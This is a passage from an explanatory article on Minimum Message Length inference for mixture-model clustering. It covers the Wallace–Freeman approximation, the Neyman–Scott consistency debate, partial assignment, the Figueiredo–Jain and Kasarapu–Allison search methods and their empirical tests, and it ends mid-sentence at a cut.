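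Finding the best code book is the larger obstacle. There are 678,570 ways to sort eleven counts into groups. For coin tosses, only groups of neighbouring counts need to be considered, which leaves 1,024 ways, and there is a quicker method than trying them all. Graham Farr and Wallace (2002), in *The Complexity of Strict Minimum Message Length Inference*, treated the problem as a search for the shortest route. Monash University's *Strict Minimum Message Length (SMML) inference* likens the method to Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard way to find shortest paths. The route runs along a road with a stop before 0 heads, a stop between each pair of neighbouring counts, and a stop after 10. A leg between any two stops represents the group of counts between them, and its length is what that group adds to $I_S$. Every route from one end to the other is a code book, and finding the shortest, which is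 the best one, requires measuring only 66 legs.

Farr and Wallace proved that an efficient algorithm exists for any problem that is essentially one-dimensional, as this one is, and that the general problem is NP-hard. Unless the complexity classes P and NP are equal, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Makalic and Schmidt call the general problem NP-complete, a term that strictly applies to yes-or-no questions. *Strict MML (SMML)* describes it as NP-hard "for most problems", but the theorem concerns the problem in general. Even for trials with three possible outcomes instead of two, the exact method that Makalic and Schmidt mention takes exponential time. A clustering problem with dozens of means and standard deviations is far too large to solve exactly.

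### The Wallace–Freeman approximation

Wallace's first attempts to publish a general method struck the referees of statistical journals, he thought, as "incomprehensible or repugnant". Peter Freeman, a statistician, had come across the method in a student's work on the geometry of megalithic stone circles, and he spent a sabbatical year helping Wallace put it in terms that statisticians would accept. Their 1987 paper, *Estimation and Inference by Compact Coding*, gives a formula that needs only the data actually observed:

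$$I(y,\theta)=-\ln h(\theta)+\tfrac12\ln|F(\theta)|-\ln p(y\mid\theta)+\frac d2\,(1+\ln\kappa_d).$$

Here $d$ is the number of free parameters, and $F(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply data determine the parameters. For a single parameter it is

$$F(\theta)=-\mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2}\ln p(y\mid\theta)\right],$$

the average curvature of the log-likelihood over the data sets that $\theta$ would produce. For several parameters $F$ is a matrix, and $|F|$ is its determinant. The formula uses an average over possible data because the receiver has to decode the estimate before knowing the data, so the grid cannot depend on them.

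The terms make more sense in a different grouping. The first part of the message has length $-\ln[h(\theta)\,w(\theta)]$, where

$$w(\theta)=\big(\kappa_d^{\,d}\,|F(\theta)|\big)^{-1/2}$$

is the volume of the cell around the estimate. The product $h\,w$ is roughly the prior probability that the parameters lie in that cell. The second part of the message has length $-\ln p(y\mid\theta)+d/2$: the readings in their ideal code, plus the half nit per parameter that rounding adds. For the mean of $n$ normal readings, $F=n/\sigma^2$ and $\kappa_1=1/12$, so $w=\sigma\sqrt{12/n}$, as before.

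When a class has an unknown mean and standard deviation, $|F|=2n^2/\sigma^4$. With flat priors over ranges $a$ and $r$, a square grid and the same estimates, the formula gives Wallace and Boulton's 1968 length for one attribute of one class, except that $n$ replaces $\sqrt{n(n-1)}$. As $n$ grows, $\tfrac12\ln|F|$ grows like $\tfrac d2\ln n$, which is BIC's entire penalty.

The 1987 formula can also handle a parameter that the 1968 message left out, the correlation between two attributes in a class. Makalic and Schmidt derive the message lengths with and without a correlation. If every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, their formulas imply that stating the correlation in a class of 50 things shortens the message only if the correlation is above about 0.28 or below about −0.28.

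For coin tosses, Makalic and Schmidt found that the approximation's expected message length is within 0.1 bits of the strict value for any number of tosses from five up. The approximation's estimate after $y$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(y+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, so three heads in ten tosses give 0.318, where strict MML gives 0.25. The cell around 0.318 is 0.51 wide, so ten tosses provide very little information about a coin's bias.

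They also simulated the difference between the means of two groups, measured in standard deviations. With five or ten readings in each group, maximum likelihood tended to overestimate the difference and the Wallace–Freeman estimate to underestimate it. With moderate or large samples the two were indistinguishable.

The approximation requires the log-likelihood to be close to a parabola across the cell and the prior to be nearly constant there. The cell must also fit inside the range of possible values, which it may not do when there is very little data. After a single toss that lands heads, the estimated chance of heads is 0.75 and the cell is 1.5 wide, although the chance must lie between 0 and 1. The formula then gives the cell a "probability" of 1.5 and the message identifying it a length of −0.41 nits. After ten tails, the estimate is 0.045 and the cell is 0.23 wide, so part of it lies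 below zero. A prior narrower than the cell causes similar trouble. Wallace's book has modified formulas for small samples and for sharply curved priors. The Fisher information must also exist and not vanish, and mixture models break this condition when a component's weight falls to zero.

### Changing the parameters

We can describe a coin by its chance of heads, $p$, or by the odds, $p/(1-p)$. *Minimum Message Length and Statistically Consistent Invariant (Objective?) Bayesian Probabilistic Inference* (Dowe, 2008) uses this pair to explain statistical invariance, the requirement that an estimate not depend on which description we pick. The peak of a posterior density does not meet this requirement, as the earlier example of the standard deviation and the variance showed.

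If a coin lands heads three times in ten tosses, and every chance of heads $p$ was again equally likely beforehand, the posterior density of $p$ is proportional to $p^3(1-p)^7$ and peaks at 0.3. To get the density of the odds from the same prior and data, we multiply by $(1-p)^2$, because the odds change faster as $p$ approaches 1, so the same probability is spread over a longer stretch. The new density peaks where the odds are 1/3, which means a chance of 0.25. On the logarithm of the odds, another common scale, the peak moves again.

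| Scale | Chance of heads at the posterior peak | Wallace–Freeman estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.300 | 0.318 |
| Odds | 0.250 | 0.318 |
| Logarithm of the odds | 0.333 | 0.318 |

The Wallace–Freeman estimate does not change when the model is reparameterized, because it uses the prior density $h$ only in the product $h\,w$, where $w$ is the width of the cell. Where the new scale stretches, $h$ falls and $w$ grows by the same factor. Strict MML is also invariant, because its code book groups data sets, and renaming the parameters does not alter the data.

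Maximum likelihood is also invariant, and gives 0.3 on all three scales. Wallace and his colleagues claimed that MML is consistent, meaning that it converges to the right answer as data accumulate, in problems where maximum likelihood is not. Their main example was a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948.

### Two readings per person

Suppose a clinic measures the blood pressure of $N$ people, twice each, with the same instrument. Person $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$, and each reading is normally distributed with mean $\mu_i$ and an error variance $\sigma^2$ that is the same for everyone. We want to estimate $\sigma^2$. Every new person adds two readings but also one unknown, $\mu_i$.

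The maximum likelihood estimate of $\mu_i$ is the average of that person's two readings. If the readings are $x_{i1}$ and $x_{i2}$, the squared deviations from all these averages add up to

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{(x_{i1}-x_{i2})^2}{2},$$

which is $N\sigma^2$ on average. Apart from constants, minus the log-likelihood is $2N\ln\sigma+S/(2\sigma^2)$, which is smallest at $\sigma^2=S/(2N)$. If the true variance is 100, this estimate converges to 50, however many people the clinic measures. Each person's average lies closer to the two readings than the true value does, and two readings are too few for the effect to wear off.

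The Wallace–Freeman message also has to state the $N$ averages. The Fisher information is $2/\sigma^2$ for each of them and $4N/\sigma^2$ for $\sigma$, so $\tfrac12\ln|F|$ is $-(N+1)\ln\sigma$ plus a constant. Wallace and Dowe used a prior that is flat for each $\mu_i$ and proportional to $1/\sigma$, which adds $\ln\sigma$. The total is

$$2N\ln\sigma-(N+1)\ln\sigma+\ln\sigma+\frac{S}{2\sigma^2}=N\ln\sigma+\frac{S}{2\sigma^2},$$

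which is smallest at $\sigma^2=S/N$. This converges to the true value of 100. The correction comes from the precision of the averages. If the instrument is less accurate, the sender can state all $N$ of them more coarsely, and this makes a larger $\sigma$ more attractive by just the right amount.

MML's supporters made broad claims based on this example. Dowe wrote in 2008 that MML appears to stay consistent on problems where the number of parameters grows with the data, and he repeated a conjecture that only Bayesian methods can be both invariant and consistent on such problems. *Strict MML (SMML)* describes the strict form as "invariant and consistent" without qualification.

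Brand (2016), in *MML is not Consistent for Neyman-Scott*, showed that the result depends on the prior. He replaced the prior $1/\sigma$ with $1/\sigma^{N+1}$, which makes the plausible range of each $\mu_i$ grow in proportion to $\sigma$. This adds another $N\ln\sigma$ to the total above, and the estimate goes back to $S/(2N)$, half the true variance. Brand proved that strict MML gives the same wrong estimate under this prior, and he listed strict MML's behaviour under Wallace's prior as unknown.

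The new prior is a Jeffreys prior, one proportional to $\sqrt{|F|}$. With any such prior, the first two terms of the Wallace–Freeman formula cancel, so the estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate. So in any problem where maximum likelihood is inconsistent, some prior makes the Wallace–Freeman estimate inconsistent too.

For the clinic, Wallace's prior is more sensible, since a worse instrument does not make people's blood pressures differ more. Brand replies that his prior is not pathological, because the same failure occurs with Wallace's prior if each person's mean reading is $\mu_i\sigma$ instead of $\mu_i$. He is right that the general claim fails. The Neyman–Scott result is good evidence for the formula combined with a suitable prior, but not for a general guarantee for short messages.

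Spanos (2013), in *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model*, blames the failure on an ill-defined model, not on maximum likelihood. An analyst can also avoid the failure without MML by keeping only the difference between each person's two readings, which has variance $2\sigma^2$ and does not depend on $\mu_i$. Maximum likelihood applied to the differences gives $S/N$, the same as the Wallace–Freeman estimate.

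Classification has the same structure as the clinic's problem. Each new thing adds an unknown, its class, and Wallace reported in 1996 that stating each thing's class outright gives inconsistent estimates of the classes' parameters.

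## What changes when clusters overlap, and how is the best number searched for?

In the earlier example of two equal groups with centres three standard deviations apart, the 1968 message is shorter with one class than with two, however large the sample. Leaving out the part of a reading's code that is the same under every hypothesis, one class takes 0.589 nits per thing, and two classes with labels stated in full take 0.594. Cutting the population at the midpoint also distorts the classes, so their centres seem to be 3.12 standard deviations apart instead of 3.

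The receiver needs the readings but not the labels. If the sender could encode each reading with the density of the whole mixture, $p(x)$, the average would be 0.527 nits per thing. Two classes would then save 0.063 nits per thing, and in a large enough sample the total saving would exceed the length of the second class's description. The table gives total lengths in nits, with the lengths of the dictionary and class descriptions calculated as in 1968 and the same constant left out as in the earlier example.

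| Things | One class | Two classes, labels stated in full | Two classes, mixture density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **113.3** | 121.7 | 114.6 |
| 200 | 222.9 | 232.9 | **219.0** |
| 1,000 | 1,096.0 | 1,112.4 | **1,044.5** |

Two classes become the better hypothesis at about 130 things. If the centres are only 2 apart, the same calculation puts the threshold at about 1,000 things. At that distance the combined density has a single peak, so anyone who defines a cluster as a peak would count one cluster where the shortest message has two components.

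The message lengths in the last column are slightly too long, because the 1968 formulas set the precision of each mean and standard deviation as if the groups did not overlap. Data from overlapping groups give less information about each group's parameters, so the sender should round them more coarsely. In *Finding Overlapping Distributions with MML*, Baxter and Oliver (1997) measured how many things MML needs before it finds two overlapping components, and changed the estimates so that MML performs better on such components.

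### How the sender recovers the label

The sender can write a label for every thing and still match the length of a code based on $p(x)$. *Mixtures* explains this as borrowing bits from later in the message.

Suppose a reading falls exactly at the midpoint between two equal classes, A and B. Its label takes one bit, and the reading takes the same number of bits in either class, so the sender may choose either label. The sender looks at the first binary digit of the code for all the later things and labels this thing A if the digit is 0 or B if it is 1. The sender then writes the label and the reading and leaves out that digit. The receiver decodes both, sees that the reading lies at the midpoint, and so knows that the sender was free to choose the label. The receiver can therefore work out the missing digit from the label and put it back. Leaving out that digit offsets the one bit the label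 takes, so the label adds nothing to the total length.

Because the choice of label depends on the code for later things, the sender has to build the message from the end.

Away from the midpoint the choice is not quite free, but the device still works on average. Let $\tau_k$ be the probability that the thing came from component $k$, given its reading. The sender uses the later digits as a source of random numbers and picks label $k$ with probability $\tau_k$. Writing the label and the reading takes $-\ln[w_k f(x\mid\theta_k)]$ nits. The choice carries $-\sum_k\tau_k\ln\tau_k$ nits of the later message on average, and the receiver can recover them. Since $w_k f(x\mid\theta_k)=\tau_k\,p(x)$, the net length is

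$$\sum_k \tau_k\big[-\ln \tau_k-\ln p(x)\big]+\sum_k\tau_k\ln\tau_k=-\ln p(x).$$

In the example, the sender recovers 0.69 nits for a thing at the midpoint, 0.48 for a thing half a standard deviation to either side, and 0.06 for a thing at the centre of a class. The average is 0.166. The full label takes 0.693 nits, so its net length is 0.527, which matches the direct calculation.

This method is called partial assignment. A program divides each thing among the components in proportion to $\tau_k$ and uses the shares to estimate the parameters. This gives the same expected length as drawing random labels, so the program never has to draw them or construct the message.

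The recovered amount is also the entropy term that ICL subtracts from BIC. ICL in effect scores a classification as though the sender wrote the random labels in full and recovered nothing. For two equal groups whose centres are $D$ standard deviations apart, the labels then add $\ln 2$ per thing to the message length whatever $D$ is, while using one class instead adds $\tfrac12\ln(1+D^2/4)$. In a large sample ICL therefore favours two clusters only when $D$ exceeds $\sqrt{12}\approx3.46$. This is a defect if the aim is to find the components that generated the data, but it is reasonable if each thing must be put in a definite group, because a division that leaves many things in doubt is then of little use.

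### Later versions of Snob

In *Intrinsic classification by MML*, Wallace and Dowe (1994) credit partial assignment to Wallace's 1986 revision of Snob. They warn that full assignment favours one component, however large the sample, whenever two normal groups are less than 2.5 standard deviations apart. For equal groups this figure is too low, and the limit is near 3.04.

The 1994 version had added the Poisson distribution, for counts, to the normal and multistate distributions, and the von Mises distribution, for angles, was to follow. *MML clustering of multi-state, Poisson, von Mises circular and Gaussian distributions* (Wallace and Dowe, 2000) describes a program with all four. The program still assumed that attributes were uncorrelated within a class, though related programs had begun to allow for correlations between attributes and between neighbouring items.

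They also argue that partial assignment is close to what strict MML would do. The strict message assigns each thing to one class, but since an optimal code looks like a random string, the labels appear to have been drawn at random with the probabilities $\tau_k$. A class built from such labels keeps its outlying members, so its mean and standard deviation are estimated correctly.

In 2000 Wallace and Dowe still treated all numbers of classes as equally likely, up to a limit such as 100. Kasarapu and Allison (2015), in *Minimum message length estimation of mixtures of multivariate Gaussian and von Mises-Fisher*, instead halve the prior probability with each extra component, which adds one bit to the message each time. Either prior has little effect on a total length of thousands of bits.

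The order in which the message lists the classes means nothing, so $T$ different classes have $T!$ equivalent descriptions. The sender can choose among these with borrowed digits, as with a label, and recover $\ln T!$ nits. This saves 0.7 nits for two classes and 8.5 for the seven classes of seal skulls. At 100 things in the table, one class still gives the shorter message, at 113.3 nits against 113.9 for two classes after this saving. The $\ln(T-1)!$ in the 1968 formula is a separate saving, which comes from the prior on the shares.

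### Why the Fisher information of a mixture causes trouble

The Wallace–Freeman formula uses the Fisher information of the whole hypothesis. For a single normal distribution, this has a short formula because the logarithm of the density is a simple polynomial in the reading. A mixture has no similarly short formula because its density is a sum, and the logarithm of a sum does not separate into a term for each component.

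Even the information about one weight is an integral with no simple form. For a mixture of two known densities $f_1$ and $f_2$ with weights $w$ and $1-w$, it is

$$F(w)=n\int\frac{\big(f_1(x)-f_2(x)\big)^2}{w f_1(x)+(1-w)f_2(x)}\,dx .$$

If the densities do not overlap, the integral is $1/[w(1-w)]$, the same as for tosses of a coin. For equal weights this is 4 per thing. For normal components with a standard deviation of 1, numerical integration gives about 3.2 when the centres are 3 apart and about 0.8 when they are 1 apart. When the two components coincide, the integral is zero, because the weight then has no effect on the combined density.

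The message-length formula breaks down as the integral approaches zero. Suppose there are 100 things and the centres are 0.1 apart. Then $F(w)$ is about 1, and the best cell for the weight is $\sqrt{12/F}\approx3.5$ wide, although a weight has to lie between 0 and 1. Stating the weight appears to take $-1.2$ nits. This length goes to minus infinity as the centres come together, so the formula subtracts the most from the message length when a component does nothing.

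A component whose weight falls to zero causes the same problem, since the data then contain no information about its mean or spread. In both cases the matrix $F$ is singular (its determinant is zero). A method for choosing the number of components must recognise superfluous ones, so this problem is not a rare exception.

### Figueiredo and Jain's criterion

Mário Figueiredo and Anil Jain proposed a way round the problem in *Unsupervised learning of finite mixture models* (2002). They replaced the Fisher information of the mixture with that of the complete data, meaning the readings and the true label of each thing. *Identifying the number of clusters in discrete mixture models* (2014) makes the same substitution for categorical data.

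Suppose there are $K$ components with $m$ parameters each. If we knew the labels, we could estimate each component separately from its own $nw_k$ things. The determinant is then a product,

$$|F_c|=n^{K(m+1)}\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}w_k^{\,m}\,|F_1(\theta_k)|\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac1{w_k},$$

where $F_1(\theta_k)$ is the information in one thing known to come from component $k$. The last product belongs to the weights. The formula treats all $K$ weights as free, although the last follows from the others. This adds the same amount for every $K$ and does not affect the choice.

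Figueiredo and Jain gave the weights and each component's parameters Jeffreys priors, the kind that cancel the Fisher information in the Wallace–Freeman formula. The prior for component $k$ cancels $\tfrac12\ln|F_1(\theta_k)|$, and the prior for the weights cancels the last product. The remaining part of $\tfrac12\ln|F_c|$ is $\tfrac{K(m+1)}2\ln n+\tfrac m2\sum\ln w_k$. Using $\tfrac1{12}$ for the cell constant adds $\tfrac{K(m+1)}2(1-\ln12)$. Collecting terms gives

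$$I=\frac m2\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}\ln\frac{n w_k}{12}+\frac K2\ln\frac n{12}+\frac{K(m+1)}2-\ln p(y\mid\theta),$$

where $K$ now counts only the components with weights above zero. A component with zero weight needs no description, so this removes one source of singularity by definition.

Labels can only add information, so the complete data (the readings plus their labels) determine the parameters at least as precisely as the readings alone. The substitution therefore makes the hypothesis longer than necessary, and the excess grows with the overlap between clusters. *Robust mixtures in the presence of measurement errors* (2007) proposes the criterion for data with known errors and therefore describes it as a bound.

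The formula resembles BIC, and Celeux and colleagues expect the two to choose similar numbers of clusters. For each parameter of component $k$, BIC adds $\tfrac12\ln n$, while the formula adds $\tfrac12\ln(nw_k)-0.74$. It uses the number of things in the component instead of the number in the whole sample, as Wallace and Boulton did in 1968, so it penalises small components less. Celeux and colleagues expect a 2014 variant by Zeng and Cheung to agree with ICL instead.

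This message length can be negative, although no real code can have a negative length. The Jeffreys priors cancel the Fisher information only up to constants, and the formula omits those constants. The nominal length for stating a component's $m$ parameters is then $\tfrac m2\big(\ln\tfrac{nw_k}{12}+1\big)$, which is negative when the component has fewer than $12/e\approx4.4$ things and falls without limit as the weight shrinks toward zero. The readings can also contribute a negative amount, because $p(y\mid\theta)$ is a density and can exceed one.

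Leaving the accuracy of measurement out of the term for the readings doesn't change which message is shortest, since including it would lengthen every message equally. The missing constants matter more because each component adds its own, so they affect the comparison between two components and three. For a normal component with no limits on its mean and variance, the constant is infinite, so the user would have to choose a range for each parameter, as Wallace and Boulton did.

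Kasarapu and Allison object to the Jeffreys priors for a related reason. Because the Fisher information cancels, stating a component takes the same length whatever its mean and spread, and only its weight matters. They also note that Jeffreys himself did not recommend the prior as an expression of real knowledge. Their own message keeps an explicit prior $h$ and the information $F$ for each component:

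$$I(K)+\Big[\tfrac{K-1}2\ln n-\tfrac12\sum_k\ln w_k-\ln(K-1)!\Big]+\sum_k\Big[-\ln h(\theta_k)+\tfrac12\ln|F(\theta_k)|\Big]-\sum_i\ln p(x_i)+\text{const.}$$

Here $I(K)$ is the length needed to state the number of components, and the first bracket covers the weights (the printed formula omits the logarithm before the factorial). The main approximation is the same as in Figueiredo and Jain's criterion: the precision of the components' parameters is set as if the components were separate. The two criteria differ in their priors.

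### One run for each number

To find candidate mixtures for a criterion to compare, most programs use the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from a guess and repeats two steps. The first calculates each $\tau_{ik}$, the probability that thing $i$ came from component $k$. The second re-estimates the weights and parameters, using these probabilities as fractional memberships. The effective size of component $k$ is $n_k=\sum_i\tau_{ik}$, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of its weight is $n_k/n$. Kasarapu and Allison instead use the MML estimate, $(n_k+\tfrac12)/(n+\tfrac K2)$, and divide the sums of squares and products of the deviations by $n_k-1$.

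EM keeps $K$ fixed and stops at a local optimum that depends on the starting guess. The simplest remedy is to run it several times for each number of components and keep the result with the best score. Kasarapu and Allison report that one group used 10 runs for each number of components and another used 20. Trying one to ten components with 20 starts each takes 200 runs, most of them for numbers of components that will not have the best score.

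The approach is still common. *Comprehensive Description of Uncertainty in Measurement for Representation and Propagation* (2026) recommends fitting a mixture for each of several values of $K$ and choosing the one with the lowest AIC or BIC. *Slicing the Gaussian Mixture Wasserstein Distance* (2025) also fits a series of mixtures, but it replaces the penalty with a distance between distributions and adds components until the fitted mixture stops changing. On 1,000 points from each of four test distributions, each with four clearly separated peaks, the distance levelled off at four components. The test did not include overlapping groups, which are the hard case for such a rule. A fit to a finite sample keeps changing a little with every added component, so someone must decide how small a change to ignore.

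### Starting with many components and deleting

Figueiredo and Jain combined estimation and selection in a single run. Their algorithm starts with far more components than the data need and lets the criterion remove some. The rule for removal follows from the formula. During an EM step, the terms that involve the weights are

$$-\sum_k\Big(n_k-\frac m2\Big)\ln w_k .$$

The weights that minimise this sum are proportional to $n_k-\tfrac m2$, provided all these numbers are positive. If $n_k$ is below $\tfrac m2$, the length falls steadily as $w_k$ goes to zero. The update is therefore

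$$w_k=\frac{\max\{0,\;n_k-\tfrac m2\}}{\sum_j\max\{0,\;n_j-\tfrac m2\}},$$

and the algorithm deletes any component whose weight reaches zero. A component survives only if its things outnumber half its parameters.

This sets a minimum size for a group, regardless of how distinct the group is. In ten dimensions, a normal component with correlations has 65 parameters, so it needs at least 33 points. Kasarapu and Allison give the example of 50 points from two equal groups. Each group has about 25 points, so the algorithm always ends with one component, however far apart the groups are.

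The fault here lies in the search, because the update removes the two-component solution before its message length can be compared with that of one component. By the formula above, two components of 25 points each add 115 nits before the readings, and one component of 50 adds 80. With two groups about eight standard deviations apart, using two components would save more than the difference of 35 nits, so the total message would be shorter.

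If the seal skulls' 30 or so measurements are treated as uncorrelated, each class has about 60 parameters and needs more than 30 members. Four of the seven classes that Snob found in 1968 had between 16 and 26 members. If we also allowed correlations, each class would have 495 parameters and need at least 248 members, more than the whole collection contains.

The deletions are also permanent. A component may shrink because EM is passing through a poor local arrangement, and the algorithm cannot restore it once it is deleted. Starting with many components also makes the early steps slow, but one long run replaces dozens of separate ones, and the many initial components make EM less likely to leave a group without a component nearby.

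*Statistical Signal Processing for Quantum Error Mitigation* (2025) adapts the method to estimate how many correct answers lie behind the noisy output of a quantum computer. Each component centres on one string of $b$ binary digits, and the formula treats the $b$ digits as $b$ parameters. The paper notes that naming $K$ strings should instead add a term of $Kb$, but leaves this for later work because the existing formula performs well enough. The formula also fits poorly because a mean takes longer to state as the sample grows, whereas a binary string is stated exactly and should take $b$ bits however many outputs the computer gives.

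In *Circula-based multivariate distributions on the flat torus, with applications in structural biology*, Carrière, Lhéritier and Cazals (2026) apply the method to the angles that describe how protein chains bend and twist. They fit mixtures in two to 14 dimensions and choose the method over AIC and BIC because it does not depend on telling the components apart by their labels, penalises poorly supported components more suitably, and accounts for the precision of the parameters.

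The second reason follows from the formula, where the penalty depends on $nw_k$. The third is only partly true, because the complete-data information sets the precision, but the Jeffreys priors then cancel everything except its dependence on the number of things. The floor on component size hardly matters in their case, because even the rarest amino acid has 296,547 observations.

### Splitting, merging and deleting

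Snob has long been able to both split and merge classes. In the version that Wallace and Dowe described in 1994, each sufficiently large class had two provisional subclasses, which the program updated as it worked. The program split a class into its subclasses when doing so was sure to shorten the message. It also kept one pair of classes as a candidate for merging. The program stopped after about 30 cycles without improvement, and because it might have stopped at a local minimum, the user could restart it from random classes. A sample script in the paper starts with seven random classes, then six, five, nine and eight, and repeats the series indefinitely.

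Kasarapu and Allison made this kind of search more systematic. Their program starts with one component. At each round it tries three changes to every component of the current mixture:

- **Split.** The program places two new means one standard deviation either side of the old one, along the direction in which the component spreads most. It runs EM on these two alone, using only the old component's share of the data, and then on the whole mixture.
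- **Delete.** It removes the component, divides its things among the others, and runs EM again.
- **Merge.** It combines the component with its nearest neighbour and runs EM again. The measure of nearness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra nits needed to encode readings from one distribution with a code designed for the other.

The program keeps whichever change shortens the message most and stops when no change shortens it. It merges only nearest neighbours, so it tries at most $K$ mergers on a mixture of $K$ components, instead of $K(K-1)/2$. A round with $K$ components therefore needs $3K$ fits of the whole mixture, or one fit when $K$ is 1. If every accepted change is a split, reaching three components and confirming that no further change shortens the message takes $1+6+9=16$ fits.

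Kasarapu and Allison illustrate the search with 900 points from three equal normal components. The centres are 2 apart along the horizontal axis, where each component has a standard deviation of 1.41, so they overlap heavily. The one-component message is 22,793 bits long. Splitting that component shortens the message, and splitting one of the resulting two shortens it further.

With this starting point, the program never handles many more components than the data justify, and it can undo a bad split later with a merger. It never estimates a weight as zero, so no component vanishes merely because it is small. To be kept, a small component still has to shorten the encoding of the readings by more than the length of its own parameters. *Modelling of directional data using Kent distributions* (2015) uses the same search for oval clusters of directions on a sphere, changing only the parameter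 estimates and code lengths.

None of these searches guarantees the shortest message. The split-and-merge program considers one change at a time, so it will miss an improvement that needs two changes together if each alone lengthens the message. In 1994 Wallace and Dowe suggested simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local minimum, and in 2000 they still listed it as a possible extension. A user can compare the message lengths from several searches, and any result longer than another is not the minimum.

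## Does the method find the right number of clusters?

The shortest possible message may still describe the wrong number of clusters. To check how often a program finds the right number, one can draw samples from a mixture whose number of components is known. Kasarapu and Allison did this for their own split-and-merge program and for Figueiredo and Jain's program, which starts with many components and deletes some. They drew 50 samples for each setting, always from components of the shape the programs assume, so the tests show MML under favourable conditions.

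### Samples from known mixtures

One test used points in a plane, half from a round normal component with a standard deviation of 1 and half from an identical component centred a distance $\delta$ away. With 800 points the two programs did about equally well, and both found two components more often as $\delta$ increased. At $\delta=2$, both settled on two components only when the sample exceeded about 3,500 points.

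The criterion requires a sample of roughly that size. With a single measurement per thing, the earlier calculation put the threshold for this distance at about 1,000 things. In a plane, a second component still saves only about 0.01 nits per point but adds six parameters instead of three, so the threshold rises to about 2,400 points. With fewer points, a program that minimises message length should usually report one component.

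Kasarapu and Allison then repeated the test with only 100 points. The table shows the mean and variance of the number of components each program found across the 50 samples. The true number is always two.

| Distance between centres | Kasarapu and Allison: mean | Variance | Figueiredo and Jain: mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.67 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.04 | 2.33 |
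| 2.2 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| 2.4 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 2.54 | 3.97 |
| 2.6 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 2.42 | 2.94 |

Figueiredo and Jain's program averages close to two components only because it found one in many samples and more than three in many others. Kasarapu and Allison's program nearly always found one. Even at a distance of 2.6, the mean and variance imply that it found two components in just five samples out of 50. Kasarapu and Allison conclude, with good evidence, that Figueiredo and Jain's program overfits. Their own one-component distributions had a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true mixture than the more complicated ones from Figueiredo and Jain's program, so they are better estimates of the distribution, even though nearly all of them have the wrong number of components.

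The programs differed more clearly in ten dimensions, again with 800 points from two equal components. Kasarapu and Allison's program found the right number more often at every distance, and in over 90 per cent of samples once the centres were about 4.6 standard deviations apart. At 3.8 standard deviations, it needed about 1,000 points to find two components on average, while Figueiredo and Jain's program still found about 1.9 with 2,000 points.

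Kasarapu and Allison also scored both programs' mixtures with Figueiredo and Jain's formula. In ten dimensions, this formula too gave the shorter length to the split-and-merge search's mixtures, so the deleting search had missed mixtures that were better by its own criterion. The same happened with the earlier example of 50 points, which the deleting program always treated as one group, even with the centres at least 31 standard deviations apart. But with 100 points in the plane, each formula gave the shorter length to its own program's mixtures, so the two criteria ranked the mixtures differently.

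The results were similar for directions in space. Kasarapu and Allison drew directions from two equal groups on a sphere, each following the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a round normal distribution for directions. When the groups were equally concentrated and their centres were 15 degrees apart, the program needed about 300 readings to find both. At 10 degrees it still found only 1.8 groups on average with 1,000 readings, and at 5 degrees it found only one. When one group was more concentrated than the other, 200 readings were enough at every angle tested.

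These experiments do not compare MML directly with BIC or ICL. Kasarapu and Allison relied instead on Figueiredo and Jain's 2002 experiments, in which the deleting program did far better than BIC, ICL and an approximate Bayesian score. An earlier comparison by McLachlan and Peel had rated ICL and that Bayesian score highest. The evidence for the newest program over BIC is therefore indirect and comes from two studies, each by the inventors of the method that won.

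### Data with established kinds

The Iris data contain four measurements on each of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. Figueiredo and Jain's program found three components, which matched the species closely. Kasarapu and Allison's found four, because it divided *Iris virginica* into groups of about 40 and 10. Under Kasarapu and Allison's formula, the message is 6,373.0 bits long with four components and 6,374.3 with three, so the odds in favor of four are only about 2.4 to one. Under Figueiredo and Jain's formula, the message is 19 bits shorter with four components than with three. Their program found three only because its search stopped before reaching the shortest message.

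Nobody knows the right number of components for a set of 155 measurements of acidity. The split-and-merge program found two and the deleting program three. Kasarapu and Allison's message is 4 bits shorter with two, which gives odds of about 17 to one in favour of two. Celeux and colleagues analysed the same data with Bayesian mixtures of two to six components, comparing the probability of the data under each, averaged over the prior. Three and four components had the highest log probabilities, −198.2 and −198.3. A prior that favours fewer components then made three about 4.5 times as probable as four.

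Matching the number of known subjects can be a poor test of how well a program clusters documents. Kasarapu and Allison represented each document as a direction determined by its word frequencies. In a collection of 3,891 documents on aeronautics, medicine and information retrieval, their program found 16 components. Only 46 documents in their published table are in a component dominated by another subject, so the components mostly subdivide the three subjects.

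Another collection held 20,000 messages from 20 newsgroups, and the program found 21 components. The components do not correspond well to the newsgroups, even though the two numbers are close. With the number of components set at 20, the match scored 0.51 on the F-measure, where a perfect match scores 1.

The stopping rule also helped determine both counts. To save time, the program stopped when no change shortened the message by at least 0.01 per cent. The newsgroup message is about 728 million bits long, so the program ignored any change that saved less than about 73,000 bits, although under MML a saving of ten bits is strong evidence for a change. The shortest message for these documents may well have many more than 21 components.

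### What the consistency theorems cover

Components can be hard to detect in small samples, so it may be fairer to ask whether the method reaches the right number as the sample grows without limit. Dowe writes that theorems by Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover support the general optimality of two-part inference, "converging to the correct answer as efficiently as possible". The theorems Barron and Cover proved in 1991 are narrower than that when applied to the number of components.

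Suppose each probability distribution in a finite or countably infinite list has a code length fixed before anyone sees the data. If the code lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality and the observations are independent draws from one distribution on the list, then from some sample size onwards the shortest two-part message always specifies that distribution.

The reasoning is short. Let $p$ be the true distribution, $q$ a rival, and $L(p)$ and $L(q)$ their code lengths in bits. The rival gives a shorter message only if it makes the data more than $2^{L(q)-L(p)}$ times as probable as $p$ does. When $p$ is true, the ratio of the two probabilities averages at most one. The chance that it ever exceeds $2^s$, however long the data run, is at most $2^{-s}$. Now set aside a finite set $F$ of rivals. The chance that any of the others ever gives a shorter message is at most

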